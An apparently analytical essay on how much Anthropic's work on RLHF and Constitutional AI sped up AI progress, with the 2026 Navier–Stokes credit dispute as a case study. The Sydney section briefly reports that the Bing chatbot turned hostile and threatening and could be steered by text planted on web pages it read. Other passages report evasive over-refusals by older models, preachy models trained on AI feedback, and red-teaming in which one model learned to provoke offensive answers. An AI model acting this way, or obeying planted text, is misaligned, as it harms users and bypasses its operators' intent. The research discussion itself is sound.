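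Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, applied the method to 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences. Pairing papers from the same year with similar future vectors gave 483,809 candidates. Most of these matched only because the data were sparse, and 162 remained after Huang required, among other things, that each paper have at least three citations from other ICLR papers. Only four of the 162 pairs were on the same topic. In a separate test for likely simultaneous discoveries, Huang found that in only 0.20% of the original candidates did neither paper cite the other and later authors often cite both. Huang concluded that simultaneous discovery is much rarer in AI than in physics, and suggested that this is because AI researchers post preprints months before a conference. A rival who would have published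 the same idea independently reads the preprint first, then cites it and builds on it.

The comparison with physics is weaker than the conclusion implies. Kim and colleagues checked some of the most likely cases of simultaneous discovery in physics and confirmed 80% of them, but they didn't estimate how common it is. When Huang checked the 80 most likely ICLR pairs, 76% passed. The test also excludes papers that cite each other, so it would have rejected Richter's and Ting's papers, one of the best-known simultaneous discoveries in physics. Huang's only confirmed pair on a single topic consists of a paper on the lengths that matter when robots fit objects together and a benchmark for robot hands, which don't sound like the same discovery.

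Huang did not test the preprint explanation and offered two others. Over nine years, one of two simultaneous papers may come to be seen as the original, and similar papers may be responding to the same earlier benchmark. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, compared more than 26,000 papers in eight fields, including machine learning, with work from the preceding five years. They found 155 pairs of passages stating the same scientific idea in 2015–2020 and 459 in 2021–2025. They detected a citation in only 5.3% of all the pairs of papers with closely matching passages, which fits poorly with the idea of orderly citation chains. But a passage is much smaller than a discovery. They also think writing with the help of language models may explain part of the rise.

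### Why publication hides the answer

If Huang is right about preprints, AI has few visible cases of independent discovery because rivals read one another's work, so the rarity of these cases is not evidence that rivals were far behind. Once a paper is out, the people most likely to have found the idea themselves read it and can no longer discover it independently. This also makes it hard to measure lead times from publication dates.

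Suppose laboratory A publishes in January, and laboratory B would have published the following January without seeing A's paper. The true lead time is 12 months. If B reads A's paper, copies the method and publishes in April, the gap between the papers is only three months. If B instead gives up because A has already done the work, and no one else publishes anything similar for three years, the gap is 36 months. Copying makes the observed gap too short and giving up makes it too long, and we can't tell which happened from the publication dates alone.

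How far along a rival is affects whether they publish or drop the project after being beaten. Hill and Stein found that most structural biologists who had finished their work when someone beat them to it published anyway, and received only about 20% fewer citations than the winner. Clancy suspects that scientists are much less forgiving of a project begun after a similar result was already public. If so, the published record tends to include rivals who were nearly finished and omit those who had barely started, which would make the typical lead look shorter than it was.

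The best evidence about a rival therefore dates from before the leader published, such as a draft, a dated experiment or a confidential submission like those in the protein database. Even then, the estimator has to consider whether the rival had heard about the leader's work from colleagues.

### When researchers could not read one another's work

Wars and secrecy have occasionally kept scientists from learning about each other's work. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and conferences with speakers from both sides largely stopped. The share of citations going to work from the other side fell by 85%. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of scientific papers from the two sides and found that they grew less alike every year until the war ended, and did not fully converge afterwards. This suggests that the two sides were not bound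 to make the same discoveries, since their titles should then have stayed about as similar as before. However, the war may also have given them different problems to solve, and titles are a better guide to what scientists studied than to what they found.

Soviet and American mathematicians were partly cut off from each other for decades. Borjas and Doran describe how Andrei Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow that trained Vladimir Arnold, who founded a new branch of geometry. They write that American mathematicians did much less in those areas than you would expect from their numbers. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis said he had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, and nobody he asked in America could help. When he asked a Soviet colleague, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems.

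These stories are about what Americans had missed, and Clancy knows of no systematic count of what both sides had found. Access to Soviet work did not much change the number of mathematics papers overall or how often they were cited. Clancy suggests that either the most important ideas had crossed the border anyway or mathematicians on both sides had found them independently.

A change in American patent law allows a more controlled comparison. In 2000 the patent office began publishing most applications 18 months after filing, instead of keeping them secret until it granted the patent. Lück and colleagues compared applications from just before and just after the change. Earlier disclosure led to 5–15% fewer later applications that overlapped with pending ones. So secrecy caused some of the duplication, but most of it continued even when inventors could have looked up the earlier work. Clancy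 also estimates that inventors reinvent at most about 8% of patented inventions within a decade. That figure could be too high if it includes failed attempts to adapt a known patent, or too low because it omits people who found the patent and gave up.

The patent results suggest that people who come second don't necessarily copy, since inventors can miss a public document. AI researchers can too, but they follow one another's preprints closely, and the lead times in dispute may be only months. The evidence from wars and patents is enough to refute the idea that someone else would always have made the same discovery at about the same time, but we can't use it to estimate how soon others would have developed RLHF or Constitutional AI.

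### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026, two groups using AI announced closely related mathematical results within half a day of each other, then disagreed about whether they had worked independently. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for the answer.

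According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced just before midnight on September 7 that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had proved blowup for several equations related to Navier–Stokes. These included the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The two had used various AI models, including OpenAI's. Twelve hours later, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

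Both groups relied heavily on a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who by 2023 had proved that the Euler equations blow up when an outside force that is not smooth acts on the fluid. The remaining step was to prove this with a smooth force. Using the same public method does not make the two groups dependent on each other, and it helps to explain how both could take the same step so close together.

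However, OpenAI explained in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it began the effort on September 1, after hearing rumours that two of the Clay Institute's prize problems had been solved. It later realised that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Its agents found the proof on September 5, after 88 hours. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the rumour that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem: "We were curious if ours could do it too." So even if OpenAI's agents found every step of the proof without help, the company started looking because of what it had heard about its rivals. The rumour also suggested that current AI could solve such problems and that they were worth spending millions of dollars on.

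Buckmaster also questioned whether OpenAI had learned of the research direction from his and Alpöge's work. The two had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and Buckmaster asked whether the company had trained its model on them. He said he did not know and was not accusing anyone. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before its release. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that a day later OpenAI called it impossible that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months had influenced the system in any way. That period includes August, when the pair completed their Euler proof, but not the earlier months of their collaboration,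 which had lasted most of a year.

Some evidence supports OpenAI. Altman said that the two approaches appeared to be different, and OpenAI pointed out that its agents had proved blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force, whereas Buckmaster and Alpöge had used one. It also said that it had assigned separate groups of agents to prove and to disprove smoothness in the Navier–Stokes problem, so the agents need not have been steered towards blowup from the start.

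An estimate based on the announcements would put the lead at 12 hours. How much the rumour sped up OpenAI's proof depends on when the company would otherwise have tried the problem. It had been training the new model since August 28 and said the model's sudden improvement was another reason for the attempt, so it might have tried within weeks anyway. If it would otherwise have started on October 1 and taken just as long, the rumour brought the proof forward by a month.

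## Human-feedback training: who else was close

OpenAI had published every essential step of RLHF before Anthropic published its own version, so removing only Anthropic's papers would not have delayed the basic method. Any speed-up would have to come from the refinements Anthropic made in 2022 or from the work its founders did while they were still at OpenAI. Dating these contributions requires looking at each component of RLHF separately, because different people introduced them in different years.

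### The method, step by step

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on example answers from about 40 contractors. The roughly 13,000 prompts came from OpenAI's customers and the contractors.

The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers doesn't take much longer than reading them, and it yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

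From these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and produces a number, r(x, y). The number has no natural unit. It gets its meaning from a formula that Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952, which works much like Elo ratings in chess:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. If it scores two points more, the prediction is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the contractors' actual choices look as probable as possible. For a pair in which the contractor preferred answer y_w to answer y_l, the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is

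loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A reward model that puts the preferred answer one point ahead has a loss of 0.31 on that pair, and one that puts it a point behind has a loss of 1.31.

Reinforcement learning comes last. OpenAI used an algorithm called PPO, which John Schulman and colleagues there had published in 2017. The language model does not receive the reward model's raw score. It receives

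R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning began, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it used to be loses 2.3β. The penalty is there because the reward model has only seen answers of the kind the earlier model wrote. Further afield its scores are unreliable, and a language model free to chase them can end up writing strange text that happens to score well. The penalty also stops the model from giving the same few answers to everything.

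Developers can then collect comparisons of the improved model's answers, retrain the reward model and go round again.

### What OpenAI had already published

Much of this was in print by June 2017. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, already used pairwise comparisons, the Bradley–Terry loss and fresh feedback throughout training. Their contractors watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, and about an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. They credited the basic approach to Akrour and colleagues (2012, 2014) and took their way of asking for preferences largely from Wilson and colleagues (2012). They claimed scale as their own contribution, since they had reduced the amount of human feedback needed far enough to train deep neural networks with it. So the idea behind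 RLHF had been public for at least five years, which supports premise 1, but nobody had used it to train deep neural networks in that time, which is a reason to be careful about premise 2.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to language, using a version of GPT-2. With only 5,000 comparisons, they trained the model to continue a passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred its output to the untuned model's 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 comparisons, the models were what the team called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source and skipped the irrelevant opening. The penalty for drifting from the original model came from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. The team also found that collecting new comparisons as the model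 improved helped with summaries of Reddit posts, where people preferred the model with fresh data to the one without it 71% of the time.

A year later, OpenAI produced good summaries with larger models and closer work with its contractors, as described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Some of the advantage came from writing longer summaries. Christiano recalls that the team polished this work until it seemed ready for production, and some members then began applying it to OpenAI's products.

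InstructGPT came out of that effort. OpenAI had made it the default model for outside developers by late January 2022, according to Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), and the paper followed in March. The work was new in its breadth, since the model had to follow almost any written instruction, but Ouyang and colleagues described it as a direct application of RLHF. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

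### What Anthropic added

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, December 2021), Anthropic's first paper on the subject, proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. It studied simple ways to achieve this, none of which used reinforcement learning. One was a long prompt of 14 invented conversations, which made a plain language model behave much like an assistant. Another was preference-model pretraining. Because human comparisons are expensive, the researchers first trained the preference model (their name for the reward model) on public data that already reflected people's preferences, such as Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia edits that other editors had reverted as vandalism. The preference model then needed fewer new comparisons to reach a given accuracy.

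The phrase "helpful, honest and harmless" caught on quickly, and Ouyang and colleagues used it to describe the aims of InstructGPT. This is poor evidence that Anthropic influenced OpenAI, because Amanda Askell co-wrote both the InstructGPT paper and the Anthropic paper that the phrase came from, and she had worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic.

Anthropic's full RLHF system followed in April 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) credits its reinforcement learning procedure to Stiennon and colleagues. Bai and colleagues thought the main difference from InstructGPT was training for harmlessness. Crowdworkers tried to provoke a 52-billion-parameter model into harmful answers, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and marked the more harmful of two replies. Anthropic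 collected about 44,000 of these comparisons and about 118,000 for helpfulness.

The two goals conflicted. At one stage, many of the models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this partly to their own instructions, which had workers pick only the worse reply. This taught the models what to avoid but not how to respond well to a harmful request. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues had anticipated the same conflict and avoided it by prioritizing helpfulness during training and leaving the "difficult design decisions" about harmful requests to later work. Google had made partial progress by collecting safety ratings for its chatbot model LaMDA, but used them for supervised training and for ranking answers, without reinforcement learning.

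Anthropic's other main addition was to update the system roughly every week, for about five weeks, with comparisons of its latest models' answers. To test whether the benefit came simply from more data, Bai and colleagues trained two models on equal numbers of comparisons. One used only comparisons of the original model's answers, while the other also used newer ones, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. This is good evidence that the approach worked on a large conversational model, but the idea wasn't new, as OpenAI had collected feedback during training in 2017 and again in 2019.

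Bai and colleagues reported that their larger models did better on most standard language tests after RLHF, which may have mattered more to rivals than either refinement. OpenAI had found that RLHF made GPT-3 worse at some of these tests, and reduced the damage by mixing in some of the original next-word training. Bai and colleagues also left out the demonstrations, and kept the drift penalty so weak that they suspected it was unnecessary. A company deciding whether to adopt RLHF would have learned that it was simpler than it had looked and did less damage to a model's abilities, but we can't tell from the papers whether any company decided on those grounds.

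### Was DeepMind's work independent?

DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, published work using RLHF before Anthropic did, and on a much bigger model. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that answers questions and supports each answer with a quotation from a web page. Human raters judged 80% of its answers to a set of factual questions to be both plausible and supported. By the time the paper came out in March 2022, the team had completed the full cycle of ratings, reward model and reinforcement learning four times for short answers and twice more for long ones, so it must have started well before Anthropic's April paper and cannot have got its method from there.

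GopherCite got its method from OpenAI. Menick and colleagues say that they follow the papers of 2017, 2019 and 2020, and Geoffrey Irving, who worked on the paper with Menick, had started OpenAI's team for RLHF on language models before moving to DeepMind. GopherCite did not depend on Anthropic's RLHF system, so it counts as a rival in an estimate that removes Anthropic's work, but not in one that removes OpenAI's.

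DeepMind also had its own reasons to be interested. Three of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper worked there, including Jan Leike, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which Leike wrote with DeepMind colleagues, set out a research programme built on learned rewards. (Leike later moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, the reverse of Irving's move, and took over Christiano's old team there in 2021.) It is quite possible that DeepMind would have applied this work to language models without any help. But the 2018 paper proposed a programme and did not present a trained language model, and Irving co-wrote both of the DeepMind papers discussed here that apply RLHF to large language models.

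The other paper, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, September 2022), is the closest match to what Anthropic had added. It introduced a chatbot called Sparrow. Glaese and colleagues broke good behaviour down into 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice, and asked raters about one rule at a time. They trained a separate reward model to predict violations. When people tried to make Sparrow break a given rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. Glaese and colleagues had read both of Anthropic's papers, borrowed "helpful, honest and harmless" with "correct" in place of "honest", and compared their data collection with Anthropic's in detail. Sparrow therefore shows how soon a second group had the technique, but not how soon that group would have had it without Anthropic's work.

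| Component | Date | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, reward-model loss and fresh feedback, on deep networks | June 2017 | Christiano and colleagues, OpenAI and DeepMind |
| RLHF on a pretrained language model, with a drift penalty | September 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues, OpenAI |
| Summaries that people prefer to human-written ones | September 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues, OpenAI |
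| Preference-model pretraining | December 2021 | Askell and colleagues, Anthropic |
| RLHF for general instructions | March 2022 (model out in January) | Ouyang and colleagues, OpenAI |
| Six rounds of feedback on a 280-billion-parameter model | March 2022 | Menick and colleagues, DeepMind |
| RLHF for harmlessness, with weekly updates | April 2022 | Bai and colleagues, Anthropic |
| Separate human judgements for each rule | September 2022 | Glaese and colleagues, DeepMind |

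### Habryka's objection and Christiano's reply

Oliver Habryka, who runs the internet forum LessWrong, disputed Christiano's claim that RLHF was overdetermined. Habryka credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, and thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI as some $10 billion of investment. He argued that if such a valuable technique was bound to come anyway, somebody else should have been building it. Yet in the long gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, he said, the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to set up RLHF was Anthropic, which he didn't count because it was largely the same people.

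Habryka's claim was right about Anthropic but too strong about everyone else, because DeepMind had GopherCite eight months before ChatGPT and Sparrow two months before. Later in the same exchange, Habryka asked for RLHF teams in organisations that were not "downstream" of Christiano's own involvement. DeepMind does not meet that stricter standard because Irving was on its team.

Some academic work comes closer. In 2019 Böhm and colleagues trained a reward model on human ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles and then used reinforcement learning against it. Ziegler and colleagues describe this as concurrent with their own work, and they list other groups that were using human reactions to train dialogue and translation systems. So at least one other group moved from games to text at about the same time, though on a smaller scale. But the 2017 paper was already two years old, so the timing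 is weak evidence of what would have happened without it.

Christiano answered Habryka by pointing to John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success, which Christiano thought would have happened even without RLHF. Christiano thought Schulman "would pretty obviously do this or something else equally good". Habryka was unconvinced. He thought Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the work if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

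Christiano's reply is persuasive about Schulman's ability, since OpenAI's RLHF used an algorithm Schulman developed. But Schulman worked at OpenAI and co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. The example shows that OpenAI could have produced something similar without Christiano's team. It doesn't show that others could have done so without OpenAI, or when Schulman would have started.

Habryka recalled, with some uncertainty, that before ChatGPT Christiano had doubted RLHF would matter so much commercially, because capabilities researchers would otherwise have been working on it. If most of the industry reasoned this way, rivals were absent before 2022 because they saw little value in the idea. Researchers compete hardest over what they expect to matter, as the protein data showed, so the wait for an independent RLHF could have been long before InstructGPT and much shorter once the first successful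 product had shown its commercial value.

### The lead time, estimated twice

If Anthropic had done no research on human feedback, the first public description of a language model trained by RLHF to follow general instructions would have arrived no later, because Ouyang and colleagues had already published one. By that measure, Anthropic's lead is zero. For RLHF aimed at harmlessness, Anthropic published in April 2022 and DeepMind followed with Sparrow in September, five months later. DeepMind had read Anthropic's work by then, so the true lead may have been longer. But if Anthropic's staff had stayed at OpenAI, they might well have added harmlessness training there just as early. A range of zero to twelve months, with a middle estimate of about five, seems fair.

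Anthropic's lead on weekly updating is close to zero, given the precedents of 2017 and 2019. Its lead on preference-model pretraining is harder to estimate, because there is no obvious equivalent from another lab to compare dates with. But this technique matters least, since a lab without it could pay for more comparisons, and OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model without it.

What would have happened without the founders' earlier work is more of a guess. Dario Amodei is an author of the 2017, 2019 and 2020 OpenAI papers, and Tom Brown, another Anthropic founder, is an author of the first two. Without them, OpenAI would still have had Christiano and Irving, and Christiano says Irving was more convinced than he was that language models were the place to try human-feedback training. But losing Amodei's push for real human feedback from the start might have delayed the 2017 result by six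 months or a year.

A delay in 2017 need not have delayed InstructGPT by as much. More than two years separate OpenAI's first results on language models from InstructGPT's release, and for part of that time the method lacked a strong enough model and a commercial reason to use it. Christiano's team was also slow for reasons unrelated to Amodei. Christiano had hoped to finish the language-model version in the first half of 2018, and says his timelines were too optimistic by a factor of about two and a half. So for a general assistant trained with RLHF, a delay of zero to twelve months is again a reasonable range, this time with most of the probability near zero. This assumes that GPT-3 arrives on schedule. If GPT-3 would have come later without Amodei, the assistant would have too, but that delay comes from scaling, and including it here would count it twice.

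| What is missing | What has to arrive | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research on human feedback | RLHF for general instructions | 0 |
| Anthropic's research on human feedback | RLHF for harmlessness | 0–12 months, perhaps 5 |
| The founders' work on RLHF at OpenAI | RLHF for games and robots | 0–12 months |
| The founders' work on RLHF at OpenAI, with GPT-3 unchanged | RLHF for general instructions | 0–12 months, probably near 0 |
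| OpenAI's whole RLHF team, including Christiano and Irving | RLHF for general instructions | Perhaps 1–3 years |

Habryka and Christiano were really arguing about the last row, which has the least evidence of the five. Most of the people it removes were not founders of Anthropic.

### Whether another technique would have done

Premise 3 does not depend on any of these dates. Christiano thought the most likely outcome without RLHF was that cruder methods would have worked just as well.

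One candidate was instruction tuning. In 2021 researchers compiled large collections of existing language tasks, rewrote them as instructions and fine-tuned models on them. Ouyang and colleagues tested the two best-known collections, FLAN and T0, by fine-tuning the full-sized GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. Their contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time.

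That result partly reflects differences in training data. The public collections favoured tasks that are easy to mark, such as classification and answering questions. These tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. OpenAI's own supervised model, which imitated contractors' demonstrations without reinforcement learning, also beat the models trained on both collections. The fairest test of RLHF is therefore to compare InstructGPT with that supervised model, and InstructGPT won 73% of the time.

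Christiano said imitation works "nearly as well", but the supervised model lost almost three comparisons in four. These are partly compatible, because a win rate measures how often people prefer an answer, not how much better it is, so a small but consistent improvement will win most comparisons. The human-feedback training also aimed specifically at contractors' preferences, although contractors who had supplied none of the training data ranked the models similarly. The experiment could not measure whether customers would have paid noticeably less for the supervised model.

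OpenAI's instruction-following models for most of 2022, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, did not use reinforcement learning, as the company later disclosed. It had fine-tuned them on demonstrations and on model answers that raters had scored seven out of seven. Text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT, was the first of its main GPT-3.5 models to use the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. So for about ten months, the company that knew most about RLHF was selling models trained with a substitute for it. The difference was so hard to see from outside that one researcher, who had blamed RLHF for the monotony of text-davinci-002's answers, had to publish a correction.

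Christiano said that the head-to-head comparisons he had seen between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 showed real but modest differences. These comparisons are the closest thing to a controlled test on a commercial product, but they are far from controlled. OpenAI warned that models trained with the same method might have had different data, and text-davinci-003 could have benefited from other improvements made in the meantime. The older model also relied on human feedback, since people had to rate the answers it imitated. The comparison therefore suggests at most that reinforcement learning could be replaced, and leaves open whether human judgement could be.

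Developers could also use a reward model without reinforcement learning, by having the language model write, say, 16 answers and showing the user only the one the reward model scored highest. Google ranked LaMDA's answers, and Anthropic used 16 candidates at a time while collecting comparisons. This takes more computing power for every answer, which is a drawback in a popular product but wouldn't prevent a developer from launching one.

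### Sydney

The discussion so far covers only how good a model's answers are on ordinary requests. One participant in the debate guessed that RLHF improved those answers only modestly and did more to help models reliably avoid bad answers. The participant also pointed out that companies decide whether to release a product largely on that reliability.

Habryka thought Microsoft had tried doing without RLHF. In February 2023 it launched a chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, in its search engine, Bing. Users found that the chatbot, known internally as Sydney, could turn hostile and threatening. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed from its behaviour that Microsoft had trained it on examples of good conversation without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, a rich company had applied the next best technique to an excellent model, and the result was "economically unviable".

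The claim about Sydney's training was a guess, and even people who accepted it disagreed about what it implied. One reply was that Microsoft had done supervised training badly, because Sydney often repeated itself and two models trained without RLHF, text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, did not. Habryka conceded that poor data could be to blame but doubted it. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training alone, it would still fail much more badly than ChatGPT. Branwen added that the comparison was complicated by Sydney's ability to read web pages, which let people steer it by planting text for it to find. ChatGPT could not be steered this way at the time.

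Sydney is a natural experiment in which at least three things changed at once. It shows how badly a careless substitute could go wrong in public. text-davinci-002 is a better guide to what a careful substitute would have done, but that model served developers and never faced millions of curious people through a free chat window. Branwen's more general point is that average scores on non-adversarial tests are weak evidence of how a system holds up against people trying to break it. That is a reason not to dismiss RLHF because the gap between the two davinci models is modest.

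If the difficulty of avoiding bad answers held products back, Anthropic's work on harmlessness deserves more weight than its place in the table suggests, because OpenAI had put that work off. But by September 2022 DeepMind had Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF to be both helpful and harmless, and Google did not release it as a product. Something other than training was holding Google back, which fits Christiano's opinion that ChatGPT's success owed more to its free and simple chat interface, and to OpenAI's willingness to release it.

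### What later training methods suggest

Researchers have since simplified the original training process. According to *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023, which trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers, using a loss based on the Bradley–Terry formula. It needs neither a separate reward model nor PPO. Another method, from 2024, doesn't need pairs either, because people judge only whether a given answer is desirable.

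A substitute for RLHF counts in the counterfactual only if someone could have found it without RLHF. Supervised fine-tuning and ranking meet that condition. DPO probably does not, because Rafailov and colleagues derived it by simplifying RLHF, starting from the same objective of maximising reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model.

Reinforcement learning has meanwhile become more important and relies less on human feedback. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, largely on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the answer. For general conversation, it still used a reward model trained on preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. Developers could therefore do without human preferences for tasks with a right answer, but they kept using them for the kind of open-ended request that InstructGPT was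 built to handle.

This complicates the case for a small effect. Judging by the chatbots of 2022, RLHF was a moderate improvement on imitation. But Christiano recalls that Irving's team had to build a good deal of infrastructure to train language models this way. If that experience helped OpenAI train later models on problems with checkable answers, comparing two chatbots from 2022 misses some of RLHF's value. Schulman's group knew reinforcement learning well enough that it might have built the same infrastructure from scratch once language models were worth the effort. How long that would have taken is still unknown, and the davinci models don't help us estimate it.

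## AI feedback: who else was close

Constitutional AI is the strongest candidate for a technique that Anthropic published first, because no rival had published a complete method like it. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a Google paper, credits Anthropic with introducing reinforcement learning from AI feedback. But other groups had already published most of Constitutional AI's parts separately, so the length of Anthropic's lead depends on which combination of parts counts as the idea.

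### How the method works

*Constitutional AI* starts with an assistant that Anthropic had trained on human feedback to be helpful, but not to be harmless. The researchers gave it 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, 42,496 written by people and the rest by a language model. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app.

The researchers then asked the model to criticise its own answer according to one of 16 written principles. It replied that hacking a neighbour's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When they asked it to rewrite the answer, it advised the user against the hacking. The researchers repeated this cycle four times for each prompt, choosing a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a plain pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones so that it would stay useful.

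In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model, the feedback model, received both answers with a principle and a multiple-choice question about which was better. One principle asked for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers took the probabilities that the feedback model gave to options A and B, and scaled them to add up to one:

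p = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

If the feedback model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, then p is 0.75. The preference model learns from p, where in RLHF it would learn from a person's all-or-nothing choice:

loss = −p log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − p) log σ(r(B) − r(A))

When p is 1, this is the same as the RLHF loss. Using the feedback model's probabilities directly worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1, because they were a fairly good guide to how often the model was right.

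Anthropic trained the preference model on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as in RLHF. So AI feedback replaced human feedback only in judging harm. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that this work "would not have been possible without prior work on RLHF", so a rival would have needed RLHF to do it first. OpenAI and DeepMind both had RLHF by late 2022.

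### What Anthropic found

The researchers first tested whether a model could judge answers. Models by then picked the better answer in well over 90% of 221 pairs from Anthropic's earlier work, so the researchers wrote 217 harder pairs. On the combined set, the largest models were nearly as accurate as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Writing out their reasoning before choosing brought them closer.

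Crowdworkers then talked to 24 versions of the trained models and compared their replies, 10,274 times for helpfulness and 8,135 times for harmlessness. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained with AI feedback were more harmless than those trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They were also almost never evasive, whereas the older models often ended sensitive conversations with a stock reply.

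This comparison was not entirely fair to human feedback. When Anthropic collected the human labels, it asked workers only which answer was more or less harmful, and they rewarded evasive answers. For the new tests, it told workers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one. The older models therefore did worse partly because Anthropic had trained them for a goal it had since dropped. New human labels might have closed much of the gap, at greater expense. AI feedback also had faults. Models trained on it for too long became preachy, or assured people who had asked harmful questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

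The experiments also leave it unclear whether the most distinctive features of Constitutional AI, the list of principles and the self-criticism, produced the gains. Using more principles did not noticeably make the revised answers more harmless. The researchers thought that drawing on all 16 principles made the preference model more robust, but they did not measure this. For large models, asking for a rewrite without any criticism first worked nearly as well.

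### What already existed

In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a research programme that included recursive reward modelling, in which people train models to help them evaluate the work of more capable models, then repeat the process. People still make the final judgement. The researchers did not train a language model this way in the paper.

Christiano recalls that when he was working on RLHF, he and others discussed using models' predictions of human judgements instead of collecting new labels, if models became good enough at making those predictions without extra training. This is the central idea of AI feedback, several years early. But he wrote this after Constitutional AI had come out, and he describes only discussions of the idea, with no experiments.

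In February 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used one language model to find faults in another, a practice called red-teaming. The first model wrote questions, the second answered them, and a classifier judged whether the answers were offensive. In one version, they used reinforcement learning to train the first model to ask questions that drew offensive answers. So a language model was already learning from another model's judgments, but the classifier was trained on human labels, and the feedback trained the model asking the questions rather than the one answering them.

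Two other projects that year came close to the first, supervised stage of Constitutional AI. Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had people criticise a model's answers, asked the model to revise the answers in response, and fine-tuned it on the revisions. At OpenAI, William Saunders and colleagues trained models to write criticisms to help human reviewers find flaws in summaries. *Constitutional AI* calls these methods "very similar" to its supervised stage. Neither project used a model's judgements as the reward in reinforcement learning.

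Written rules were not new either. Google had raters check LaMDA's answers against written safety objectives, and Sparrow, with its 23 rules, is the nearest precursor. Glaese and colleagues gave Sparrow's rule model the text of a rule along with the conversation, and the model's estimate of whether Sparrow had broken the rule counted towards the reward. But this still required raters. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report in OpenAI's paper *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that people had to annotate more than 14,000 conversations for Sparrow.

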